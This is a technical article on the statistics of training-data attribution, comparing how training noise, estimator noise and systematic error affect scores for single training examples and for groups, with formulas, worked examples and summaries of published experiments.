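# Noise and stability in training-data attribution: scores for groups of data compared with scores for single examples

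## What attribution scores measure and where their errors come from

Training-data attribution estimates how much parts of a training set changed the trained model's behaviour. An attribution method takes one or more trained models and a behaviour of interest, and returns a number for each training example. Researchers use these numbers to find mislabelled or poisoned examples, decide which data to keep, and explain single predictions. The field is also called data valuation or influence analysis. Its oldest ideas come from linear regression, where statisticians wanted to know how far a single outlier could pull a fitted line (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*).

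Suppose we train a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training, and then show it a new photograph of a frog. The *query* is the test input or behaviour whose measured value we want to attribute. Here it could be the network's confidence in the right answer, written as the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to "frog". At $p = 0.9$, this is about 2.2. Some of the training photographs raised this number and others lowered it. An attribution score estimates the direction and size of one training photograph's effect.

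### The true effect of an example and of a group

The natural way to pin down "how far" is to train once with the photograph and once without it, and subtract. The trouble is that two trainings on exactly the same 50,000 photographs also give two different numbers. The network starts from random weights, meets the photographs in a random order, and often sees them after random flips and shifts. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the same idea as a sum. If $f(S,\xi)$ is the query's value after training on the set $S$ with random seed $\xi$, then

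$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi).$$

Here $F(S)$ is the expected value over all seeds, and $\varepsilon$ is *training noise*, the variation between runs on the same data, which averages to zero.

The *true effect* is a difference between two such expected values. For a full training set $D$, a single example $i$ and a group $G$,

$$\delta_i = F(D) - F(D\setminus\{i\}), \qquad \Delta_G = F(D) - F(D\setminus G).$$

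Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, define the effect of an example and of a group in just this way. A positive $\delta_i$ means that the photograph's presence raises the frog's log-odds on average. (Papers that use the loss as their query often subtract in the other order, so that helpful examples still come out positive.)

These definitions don't depend on the seed, so $\delta_i$ is a fixed number, although nobody can observe it in a single run. It measures only the effect on the mean, so a photograph that makes the log-odds vary more from run to run without changing their average has a true effect of zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose other measures for such cases, including the change in variance. The group effect $\Delta_G$ need not equal the sum of its members' $\delta_i$. That equality, called additivity, is an extra assumption that often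 fails.

### How the methods arrive at a score

Leave-one-out retraining measures $\delta_i$ directly by removing the example, retraining the model, and recording the change. For CIFAR-10, this takes 50,001 training runs with a single seed each, and a multiple of that with several seeds. The other methods are all ways to avoid this much retraining.

Datamodels, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in *Datamodels* (2022), use one set of retrained models to score all the training examples. The method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the query's value from which examples were present. Each example's score is its coefficient in the regression. This still takes a lot of compute, since the fit may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

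Influence functions avoid retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took this tool from robust statistics and applied it to modern classifiers. They ask how the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ would move if one example's weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount, and extend that rate of change in a straight line to full removal. In the notation used here,

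$$\delta_i \approx -\tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, $H$ measures how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. It has as many rows as the network has parameters, so for large networks people replace it with something cheaper to invert. EK-FAC is one such replacement, which approximates the curvature layer by layer.

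*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which leaves out the Hessian. At each of several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), TracIn takes the dot product of the loss gradients for the training example and the test example, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds up the results. A positive product means a training step on one example lowers the loss on the other.

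TRAK, developed by Park and colleagues, replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters and compresses each example's gradient with a random projection. It then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression and averages the result over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. Finally, it shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

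### Three operations called group attribution

A *group score* is one attribution score for a set of $m$ examples. For instance, if the 50,000 photographs came from a few dozen websites, each website could get one score. There are two ways to compute a group score. People also use "group attribution" to mean retraining without the group, which measures $\Delta_G$ and involves no attribution method.

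The simplest group score is the sum of the members' scores. As Park and colleagues observe, the vast majority of attribution methods already treat a set's importance as the sum of its members' importances, so summing adds no assumption. Summing saves no computation, because every example still needs its own gradient.

One can also score the set directly from its combined gradient. Ley and colleagues add up the members' losses, take the gradient of the total, and use it in the formula in place of a single example's gradient. With $k$ groups, the method needs $k$ gradients instead of $n$, and speed is the main reason they give for using it.

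For influence functions and TracIn, scoring a group directly from the gradient of its total loss gives exactly the sum of its members' individual scores, if the checkpoint and Hessian are the same. The two are equal because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and both formulas are linear in the training gradient. Scoring the group this way therefore changes the amount of computation but not the accuracy.

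TRAK is different, because its stand-in for the Hessian is itself a total over training examples. Ley and colleagues treat this matrix as an empirical Fisher matrix, which adds up $g_i g_i^{\top}$ over all examples, with $g_i$ the gradient of example $i$. Their group version adds up the same product for each group's summed gradient. For a group of two that gives

$$(g_1+g_2)(g_1+g_2)^{\top} = g_1g_1^{\top} + g_2g_2^{\top} + g_1g_2^{\top} + g_2g_1^{\top},$$

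and the last two terms were not in the original. If the two gradients point in opposite directions and have equal length, the pair vanishes from the matrix altogether. Ley and colleagues expect the discrepancy to be small when the gradients within each group are aligned. Even then some caution is in order: $m$ identical gradients enter the group matrix with weight $m^2$ where they used to have weight $m$. If all groups are equally large, this only rescales every score by the same factor. If they are not, it can change the ranking.

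Retraining without each of $k$ groups in turn takes $k+1$ trainings per seed, which is feasible for a few dozen websites, whereas 50,001 trainings were not. The result includes the joint effects of a group's members, even those that no sum of single scores contains. For example, if two photographs are near-copies, removing either one may change almost nothing while removing both changes a good deal.

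### Sums and means

A group's score can be the sum or the mean of its members' scores, and papers do not always state which they use. The two can rank groups differently when group sizes vary. When all groups have $m$ members, the sum is $m$ times the mean, so the rankings are identical.

If one website supplied 1,000 photographs with an average score of 0.002 and another supplied 20 with an average score of 0.05, their summed scores would be 2.0 and 1.0. The larger website would rank first by sum, but the smaller one would rank first by mean, with a mean 25 times as high. For any two groups with positive means, the sum ranks group $A$ above group $B$ whenever the ratio of $A$'s size to $B$'s, $m_A/m_B$, is larger than the ratio of $B$'s mean score to $A$'s, $\mu_B/\mu_A$.

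Both rankings are valid, but they suit different decisions. The sum estimates $\Delta_G$, so it suits deciding whether to drop a whole website, and it is the only one of the two that leave-one-group-out retraining can check without rescaling. The mean is more useful for deciding, for example, which website to collect another hundred photographs from. Ley and colleagues allow groups of different sizes and define the group loss as a sum, which gives the summed score. But much training code averages the loss over a batch by default, and anyone who runs the same procedure with such a loss gets mean scores, perhaps without noticing.

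The choice between sum and mean also affects which groups rank highest by chance. If every score is pure noise, independent across examples, with standard deviation $s$, then the sum over a group of $m$ examples has standard deviation $s\sqrt{m}$ and the mean has $s/\sqrt{m}$. For the two websites above, the sums have standard deviations of about $32s$ and $4.5s$, while the means have about $0.03s$ and $0.22s$. Ranking by sums will therefore tend to put large groups at both ends of the list, and ranking by means will tend to put small groups there, even when no group has a real effect.

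### Where the error comes from

Write $\hat\tau_i(\zeta)$ for the score that a method computes for example $i$, where $\zeta$ stands for all of the method's own randomness. Its distance from the true effect has two parts:

$$\hat\tau_i(\zeta) = \delta_i + b_i + \gamma_i(\zeta).$$

The term $\gamma_i$ is *estimator noise*, which averages to zero over $\zeta$. The term $b_i$ is *systematic error*, the part that remains after averaging over all the method's randomness. The same split holds for a group score, with $\Delta_G$ in place of $\delta_i$. (Some methods give scores in arbitrary units, so $b_i$ only means something once the scores are on the scale of the query.)

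Much estimator noise comes from the choice of model. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all use gradients from particular trained networks, and training with another seed would have given different gradients. The randomness of training therefore adds training noise to the query's value and estimator noise to the scores, and retraining with more seeds does not reduce the noise in the scores. Methods also add their own randomness. Vary and colleagues list the random projections in TRAK and the random sampling in EK-FAC, and the faster of the two procedures that Koh and Liang describe for the inverse Hessian uses a random sample of training points. The usual remedy is to run the method $E$ times independently and average the scores, which divides the variance of $\gamma_i$ by $E$. Within a single run, however, all 50,000 scores come from the same network and projection, so the errors of different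 examples need not be independent.

Systematic error has more varied causes. Influence functions assume that the trained parameters minimise a strictly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strictly convex, and training usually stops short of a minimum. Datamodels estimate an example's average effect across random subsets of the training data, often half the size of the full set, and this average may differ from the example's effect in the full set. The practical form of TracIn uses gradients from only a handful of checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions may reduce accuracy.

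TracIn divides the fall in test loss over training among the training examples, and in the idealised version described by Garima and colleagues, the scores add up to exactly that fall. Because TracIn does not estimate $\delta_i$, using more checkpoints would not close the gap between the two. If the training set holds two copies of the same frog image, each copy can receive credit for the steps that used it, but the true effect of removing one copy is close to zero because the other remains. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn, and for some purposes they may well be right, but it is a systematic error when the scores are compared with the true effect defined above.

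Anyone who wants to check a score against reality has to retrain, and the retrained value carries training noise of its own. With $R$ runs on the full data and $R$ runs without example $i$, all with independent seeds, the difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the training noise (taken as equal on both sides). To bring its standard deviation down to a tenth of $\sigma_\varepsilon$ takes 200 runs on each side. The expected squared disagreement between a score and such a reference value $\hat\delta_i$, if the two use independent randomness, is then

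$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\tau_i - \hat\delta_i)^2\big] = b_i^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma_i) + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

Even a perfect method would appear to have an error equal to the last term. The same problem affects the linear datamodeling score, the field's usual benchmark, which correlates predicted outputs with the actual outputs of models retrained on many subsets of the training data.

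Grouping reliably reduces only errors that are independent from one member of the group to the next. Estimator noise from a shared checkpoint may not be independent, and systematic errors may all push scores in the same direction. Training noise comes from the training run rather than from individual examples, so a run without one photograph and a run without a thousand each contain a single draw of it. The question is therefore which of these three kinds of error grouping reduces relative to the effect it is meant to reveal, and for what kinds of group.

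## The effect of one example compared with the variation between training runs

The argument for scoring groups usually starts from the claim that a single example, such as one photograph among 50,000, changes the model too little for its effect to be distinguished from the ordinary variation between training runs. Whether this is true depends on the ratio of the example's true effect, $\delta$, to the standard deviation of that variation, $\sigma$.

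### How many runs it takes to see one effect

With $R$ independent runs with the photograph and $R$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$, the square root of the variance given earlier. Researchers often treat an effect as visible once it reaches two standard errors. Setting $\delta = 2\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$ and solving for $R$ gives the number of runs needed on each side:

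$$R = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

As an illustration, take $\delta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ on the log-odds scale. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, a typical change of seed then moves that probability by a little under 0.01, and the photograph moves it by about 0.0001. The formula gives $8 \times 0.01 / 0.000001 = 80{,}000$ runs on each side. Neither input comes from an experiment, and the answer is very sensitive to their ratio. An effect of a tenth of $\sigma$ needs 800 runs on each side, and an effect as large as $\sigma$ needs eight. (For a group, $\Delta_G$ takes the place of $\delta$, so an effect ten times as large needs a hundredth of the runs.)

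Even 80,000 runs is on the low side. When the true effect equals two standard errors, the measured difference falls below that threshold half the time, and exceeding it 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs. Testing all 50,000 photographs would take four billion training runs, because the full-data runs can be reused but each photograph needs its own 80,000 runs that leave it out. If no photograph had any effect, about 2,300 would still pass the two-standard-error test by chance.

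The influence-function formula has a factor of $1/n$, which suggests that a typical example's effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the training set's size, $n$. If the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, stays roughly the same, doubling the data quadruples the number of runs needed to detect that effect. So the effect should be smaller relative to the variation between runs in large training sets than in the tiny ones researchers can test.

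Sharing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If each run without the photograph uses the same starting weights and data order as a run with it, the two values of the query will tend to move together. If their correlation is $\rho$, the number of runs required falls to $8\sigma^2(1-\rho)/\delta^2$, so $\rho = 0.9$ would cut 80,000 runs to 8,000. The expected difference is still $\delta$, so sharing seeds doesn't bias the estimate. In practice, $\rho$ depends on how quickly two runs diverge once a single batch differs, and neural networks can diverge very quickly.

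### What small networks showed

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, removed training images one at a time from two small handwriting datasets and retrained a simple convolutional image classifier. One dataset had 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, and the other had about 800 images of the letters A and B. They kept the starting weights the same within each comparison, then repeated the experiment from other starting weights, using four seeds in all.

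For each test image, the highest-scoring tenth of the training images under one seed overlapped with the top tenth under another by 18.8% for the digits and 11.6% for the letters, where chance alone would give 10%. The rank correlations were close to zero. The runs in every comparison had the same starting weights, so sharing the seed for those weights did not make the scores consistent here.

K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining cannot serve as the gold standard for attribution methods, and they recommended averaging scores over many models. They are surely right that one retraining per example is a poor standard, but four repetitions are too few to show whether there are stable effects that the noise hides. Their tasks also offered few effects to detect, since the networks classified 95% to 100% of the images correctly and most training images were probably redundant.

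Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, used a statistical test to compare the effect of one training image with the variation between training runs. They used 150 training images from three classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 500 from CIFAR-10. For each image, they trained networks with and without it under ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. They then computed a p-value for each pair of a training image and a test image, which is the probability of a difference at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. There were 135,000 pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

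Some of their experiments varied the starting weights between seeds, while others kept the same starting weights and varied only how the images were batched. The table gives the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining and the source of randomness listed in the paper's appendix.

| Network | What varied between seeds | MNIST, 150 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
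| Two-layer convolutional | Batches | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Three-layer convolutional | Starting weights | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer | Batches | 0.786 | 0.777 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that stable pairs were "practically non-existent" for the vision transformer, a larger architecture that started from pretrained weights, with only a small set of added parameters updated during training. They concluded that noise often hides the effect of a single example, that starting weights add more of this noise than batches do, and that the problem is worse in larger models.

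The evidence on model size is weaker than it appears. The main text reports 0.370 for the three-layer network and 0.025 for the two-layer network. But the appendix lists the three-layer runs as varying the starting weights, and the two-layer network scored 0.331 under that condition, so the extra layer made almost no difference. The comparison with the vision transformer holds the source of randomness fixed, but it compares a pretrained network with one trained from scratch.

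The average p-value showed no clear trend with dataset size either. For the two-layer network on MNIST, it rose from 0.058 with 30 training images to 0.714 with 90, then fell to 0.331 with 150. On the full 60,000 images it was 0.761, though from a sample of only 1,000 pairs. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.54 and 0.69 for every size from 100 to 600. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the later fall to effects being small in larger datasets and so varying less. This does not fully explain the fall, because the p-value depends on the ratio of the effect to the noise, which stays the same if both shrink by the same factor.

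The average p-values of 0.69 and 0.79 mean that the test overstated the noise in those experiments. If no example had any effect, a well-behaved test would spread its p-values evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and real effects can only lower that average. The test likely overstated the noise because runs with and without an image shared their starting weights, while the variance formula pairs every model trained with the image with every model trained without it, as if they were independent. The formula as printed also divides by all 2,500 pairings, which understates the noise and could make the 0.025 too optimistic. The near absence of stable pairs in the vision transformer also suggests overstated noise, because chance alone should have put about 5% of pairs below the usual threshold of 0.05.

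A high p-value is weak evidence that an effect is negligible. Rearranging the formula for $R$ gives the smallest detectable effect, $\sigma\sqrt{8/R}$. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the 50 models on each side are equivalent to between 10 and 50 independent runs. With independent seeds, the smallest detectable effect is therefore roughly $0.4\sigma$ to $0.9\sigma$. An example could have an effect of $0.1\sigma$, which might matter a good deal when added to the effects of many similar examples, and this design would usually miss it. Nguyen and colleagues did establish that a researcher with ten seeds can seldom tell whether a single example has an effect.

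### Scores that change with the order of the data

Retraining experiments measure an example's effect directly. Attribution methods that estimate the effect without retraining also produce scores that change from run to run. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One of these images got a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later.

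Researchers trained models under several seeds that shuffled the data, selected the most influential examples from each run, and measured how much the selections overlapped. The overlap was low for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. Someone who deleted the images ranked "most harmful" in one run would therefore delete a rather different set if they used another run.

This is estimator noise, though, so we can infer little from it about the size of the true effects. TracIn scores an example by how much the loss falls at the steps that used it, and an early step may well lower the loss more than a late one. The image's average effect $\delta$ could therefore stay the same while its score fluctuates.

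Panda and colleagues propose building the noise into the score. Their score measures how easily one could tell, from the query's value after training, whether a run had included the example. If the values with and without the example follow bell curves of equal width, the score depends only on the distance between the curves divided by their width, which in the notation used here is $\mu = \delta/\sigma$. The formula for the number of runs then becomes $R = 8/\mu^2$. Their method, f-INE, estimates $\mu$ without retraining by comparing gradients from batches that contain the example with gradients from batches that don't, at many points within a single run.

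The researchers tested f-INE on a language model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions that included 50 subtly hostile to Joe Biden, and did the same for the topic of abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. For Biden, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted instructions in the top fifth, against 44% for LESS. Its scores also varied less across three seeds. The standard deviation of an example's score, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was on average 64% lower than with LESS.

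Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and dividing it by the mean inflates the result for any method whose scores are near zero. f-INE takes the largest value over a range of thresholds, which tends to keep its scores away from zero, so this may explain some of its advantage. Panda and colleagues also checked the rankings against planted and mislabelled examples rather than by retraining without each example. Their results support using f-INE to detect bad data but don't show how well its scores track $\delta$.

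### Evidence that single effects are there

If the noise only hides the effects of single examples, enough repeated training runs should reveal them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They used an attribution method that differentiates through the training run to predict the effect of removing each of several training examples. They then retrained without each example, using many seeds.

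In individual runs, they found a correlation near zero between predicted and actual values, much as earlier critics had reported. When they averaged over seeds before comparing, the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The differences between those means were tiny but real, and the method predicted them largely correctly. They describe leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken.

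On K and Søgaard's digits, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between leave-one-out scores from two seeds was 0.043. If each score is a fixed true effect plus independent noise, the noise has about 22 times the variance of the true effects across examples. Averaging about 100 runs per example would then raise the correlation between measured scores and true effects to roughly 0.9. This is a rough calculation from four seeds, but its result is in the same range as that of the concrete experiment. It suggests that K and Søgaard's data are compatible with stable effects that they had too few runs to detect.

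Establishing one particular effect that is a hundredth of the noise takes 80,000 runs. A correlation across examples can take only hundreds because it depends on how widely the effects spread, so a handful of strong examples can produce it even if the weakest effects remain undetectable. The concrete experiment also used a small network and a small dataset. By the $1/n$ argument, reaching the same correlation on 50,000 photographs would take many more runs, and we can't assume that a few hundred would be enough for a language model.

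Some single examples have effects large enough to detect with very few runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found training examples that networks memorise and that have large effects. A network memorises an example if it classifies the example correctly after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. For instance, networks might correctly label a badly lit photograph of an unusual frog in 90% of runs with it and 40% of runs without it, an effect of 0.5 on the chance of a correct label. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 0.25, so the formula gives at most $8 \times 0.25/0.25 = 8$ runs with the photograph and 8 without it.

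In that illustration, the query is the unusual photograph itself. Its effect on a photograph of another frog is likely to be much smaller, unless the two pictures are closely alike. Memorised examples therefore show that the premise doesn't always hold, but they don't show that it fails for the typical pair of a training photograph and a test photograph. Nguyen and colleagues also found some pairs with low p-values in every experiment with a convolutional network, and they advise using attribution only for such pairs. With a threshold of 0.05 and 135,000 pairs, however, chance alone could produce several thousand low p-values, so anyone who follows that advice should confirm the chosen pairs with fresh seeds.

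The premise is about right for a typical example in a large training set when the query is an average over seeds and the budget is a few dozen runs. It fails for memorised examples and near-copies. It concerns only how many runs are needed to measure an effect, not whether the effect exists.

### When variation between seeds is not an error

All of this takes $\delta_i$, the average over seeds, as the thing to estimate. Someone who wants to explain one particular trained model may care about something else. Hold the seed $\xi$ fixed and define the effect within that run as

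$$\tau_i(\xi) = f(D,\xi) - f(D\setminus\{i\},\xi) = \delta_i + \varepsilon(D,\xi) - \varepsilon(D\setminus\{i\},\xi).$$

The last two terms are noise in an estimate of $\delta_i$, but they are part of the example's effect in this run. The example can change this model's log-odds by 0.05 because of the batch it fell into, even if its average effect over other seeds is zero. The correct value of $\tau_i$ can therefore differ between seeds.

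This target takes much less computation to check. If the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly, one retraining with the same seed measures $\tau_i(\xi)$ without sampling error. However, "the same seed" is hard to define once an example is removed, because deleting it can shift every later example into a different batch. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this shift by leaving the example in place and giving its loss a weight of zero. *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of SGD* (2019) replaced the example with another, so that with a fixed seed the batches differ only where the replaced example would have appeared.

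Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the fixed run as their target. Their method belongs to a family that Mlodozeniec and colleagues call unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in one example's weight through every step of training. Write $r_t$ for the sensitivity of the parameters at step $t$ to reducing the weight of example $i$. It starts at zero and, for plain gradient descent on batches of size $B$, changes by the rule

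$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\mathbf{1}[i \in B_t]\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $B_t$ is the batch, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and $\mathbf{1}[i \in B_t]$ equals 1 if the batch contains the example and 0 otherwise. Each time the example appears in a batch, it adds a term to the sensitivity. Every step also shrinks or stretches the earlier terms, depending on the curvature of the loss. After the last step $T$, the estimated effect is $-\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top} r_T$. Unlike ordinary influence functions, which use only the end of training, this calculation depends on when the example appeared and what came after it.

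The method can still make errors because, like influence functions, it estimates the effect of fully removing an example by extrapolating linearly from a rate of change. If removing the example would send training down a quite different path, the estimate can be wrong even though nothing in it is random. But a difference between the scores from two seeds no longer indicates a problem, and users should not average the scores to remove it.

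When the training run is fixed, training noise is also no reason to group examples. An effect of 0.001 is as measurable as an effect of 1, because there is no variation between seeds to hide it. Grouping might still help with the method's errors or make the results easier to read, but those benefits need their own evidence.

The right target depends on how the score will be used. An investigator who wants to know why a released model gave a particular answer needs the score for the fixed run, since other seeds would have produced models that nobody is using. A developer who plans to remove an example and repeat the training with the same seed also needs the score for that run. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that some applications call for the value of data in one specific run.

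Choosing or cleaning data for future training calls for the average score across training runs, because the next run will have a new seed. Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled 10% of their training images and ranked every image by its influence on itself, a common way to find wrong labels. Rankings from single models found widely varying shares of the mislabelled images, so a ranking from one model is unreliable. Paying people for their data seems to call for the average too. Otherwise a contributor's payment could depend on the order in which the files were used in training, as in the experiment with two swapped images.

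Some decisions depend on more than the average effect of removing an example. Panda and colleagues imagine one bad example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The two removals have the same average effect. A team that will train only once would probably prefer the certain gain, while a team that trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second example. A team that wants consistent results may care most about the variance between runs.

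These targets can rank data very differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues took 20 versions of the concrete dataset, each missing a random tenth of the examples, and ranked them by the change in the query's mean and again by the change in its variance. The positions of the 20 versions in the two rankings differed by a total of 129.7 places on average, close to the 133 expected for unrelated rankings. Some of this disagreement is noise, because variances are hard to estimate from the 50 seeds they used. On MNIST the total was 106.3, so the two rankings agreed slightly more.

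A fair test of a method also depends on which quantity it estimates. If a method estimates $\tau_i(\xi)$, comparing it with retraining under a new seed is unfair because the new seed adds variation that the method isn't meant to predict. If it estimates $\delta_i$, a single retraining is too noisy to judge it, with or without a shared seed. Either mismatch can cause the low correlations with leave-one-out retraining in older papers, so these correlations are poor evidence against a method unless the retraining matched its target.

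## How signal and noise change when a group is removed

A model retrained without 100 photographs is no noisier than a model retrained without one, as long as the 100 are a small part of the training set, because each retrained model carries a single draw of the training noise. But the group's true effect $\Delta_G$ can be far larger than any member's. How much larger depends mostly on whether the members affect the query in the same direction.

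### Aligned, random and cancelling groups

Suppose for now that effects add up, so that $\Delta_G = \sum_{i \in G}\delta_i$, and that every photograph changes the frog's log-odds by the same amount $\delta$, up or down. If all $m$ members change the log-odds in the same direction, the group is aligned and its effect has size $m\delta$. If each member is independently equally likely to raise or lower them, the group's effect has mean zero and variance $m\delta^2$, so its typical size is $\sqrt{m}\,\delta$. If helpful and harmful members balance exactly, the effect is zero.

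The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Removing a group of $m$ examples instead of one divides that number by $m^2$ if their effects are aligned, but only by $m$ if the signs are random. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, one photograph needed 80,000 runs with it and 80,000 without it. The table gives the corresponding figures for groups of 100.

| Group of 100 photographs | Size of $\Delta_G$ | Runs on each side |
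|---|---|---|
| All helpful | 0.1 | 8 |
| 60 helpful, 40 harmful | 0.02 | 200 |
| Random signs, typical case | 0.01 | 800 |
| 51 helpful, 49 harmful | 0.002 | 20,000 |
| 50 helpful, 50 harmful | 0 | No number is enough |

The number of runs needed varies widely around 800 from group to group. In about one random-sign group in twelve, the examples' effects cancel exactly, and 38% of the groups have an effect of 0.004 or less, which takes at least 5,000 runs to detect.

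Large groups need surprisingly little alignment. If a website's photographs have effects with mean $\bar\delta$ and variance $v$, a random sample of $m$ of them has an expected squared effect of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_G^2] = m^2\bar\delta^2 + m v.$$

The first term comes from the shared direction and the second from chance. The first is larger once $m$ exceeds $v/\bar\delta^2$. If 55% of the photographs help and 45% harm, that threshold is about 99 photographs. For 10,000 photographs from the same website, the shared part is $1{,}000\,\delta$ and the chance part only about $100\,\delta$. A slight average tendency that is too small to notice in a group of 20 can therefore account for most of the effect of a whole source.

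### How measured effects grow

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this growth for a perfectly aligged group, identical copies of one document. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and replaced 0.135% of its 50 billion tokens with their own documents, including scientific papers that they inserted between 1 and 32 times. Their query was the log-likelihood per token that the model gave to the inserted paper. They compared it with the value in the developer's official run, then subtracted the change for a similar paper that they had left out by coin flip.

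| Copies inserted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (nats per token) | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.328 | 0.726 |

The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, $m$, as the formula predicts. The best-fitting exponent was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.04. Between two official runs with different seeds, the differences in log-likelihood on unseen documents had a standard deviation of 0.0075. The effect of one copy was about three times this standard deviation, and the effect of 32 copies was nearly 100 times as large as the standard deviation.

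This is a favourable case, since a document affects its own likelihood much more than it affects most other queries. Banaei and colleagues also added documents instead of removing them. They trained only one model with the insertions, so they could not check whether the seed noise changed with the number of copies.

Another of their results concerns scientific papers, which are closer to an ordinary group and made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Papers that the model had never seen also became more likely, by 0.042 nats per token on average. That is more than five times the difference between seeds, and larger than the extra gain from inserting a paper once. A single paper presumably has very little effect on an unrelated one, but thousands of them shifted the model in the same direction. More inserted text did not always produce a larger shift. Edited Wikipedia pages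 made up more of the inserted tokens than other Wikipedia pages did, but the likelihood of unseen edited pages changed less.

The best measurements of removals come from *Datamodels*, which selected between 10 and 1,280 training images for each test image, removed them, and compared the average output before and after retraining. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the paper estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would make the average model misclassify the test image. For a fifth of them, it estimated that removing fewer than 40, or 0.08% of the training set, would be enough. Retraining confirmed that the estimated set was large enough for over 90% of the 300 test images.

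These experiments also test whether the effects of single examples add up to the effect of the group. Across all the removals, the sum of the members' datamodel weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured effect. Part of this correlation arises because larger removals have larger effects, but it suggests that adding effects is a fair approximation for groups of up to about 2.6% of CIFAR-10. The approximation can still fail badly for particular groups, such as groups of near-copies.

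Groups chosen for their high scores are made up of examples selected to affect the result in the same direction, so removing one can have a very different effect from removing a random group of the same size. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on biology-related text and attributed its performance on a biosecurity test to individual tokens. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003. They report no repeated seeds for this comparison, so the 0.003 increase could be entirely training noise.

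Even tests that repeat training with different seeds often use very few. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) removed the highest-scoring images for a test image and retrained under three seeds to see whether the model now misclassified it. If the full-data side also had three runs, the smallest effect visible at two standard errors would be about $1.6\sigma$. In the frog example, this is 0.16, the effect of 160 aligned photographs. Such a test can confirm the effect of a strong aligned group but will miss that of most random groups.

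### Unequal effects and mixed sources

Real effects differ in size. For an aligned group this matters little, because the total is still $m$ times the average effect. But if one photograph has an effect of 0.05 and the other 99 have none, the group needs 32 runs on each side, as many as that photograph would need alone. When researchers add members in order of score, each new member tends to be weaker than the last, so the group's effect grows more slowly than $m$.

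A source that contains both helpful and harmful documents is harder to measure because their effects partly cancel. The website with 60 helpful and 40 harmful photographs has a total effect of 0.02, which takes 200 runs on each side to measure. The helpful photographs alone have an effect of 0.06 and take only 23 runs on each side, and the harmful ones take 50. The whole website is therefore harder to measure than either part, even though it is larger. If the team can only keep or drop the whole website, 0.02 is still the right number. If it could filter the photographs, splitting the group would give a clearer and more useful measurement.

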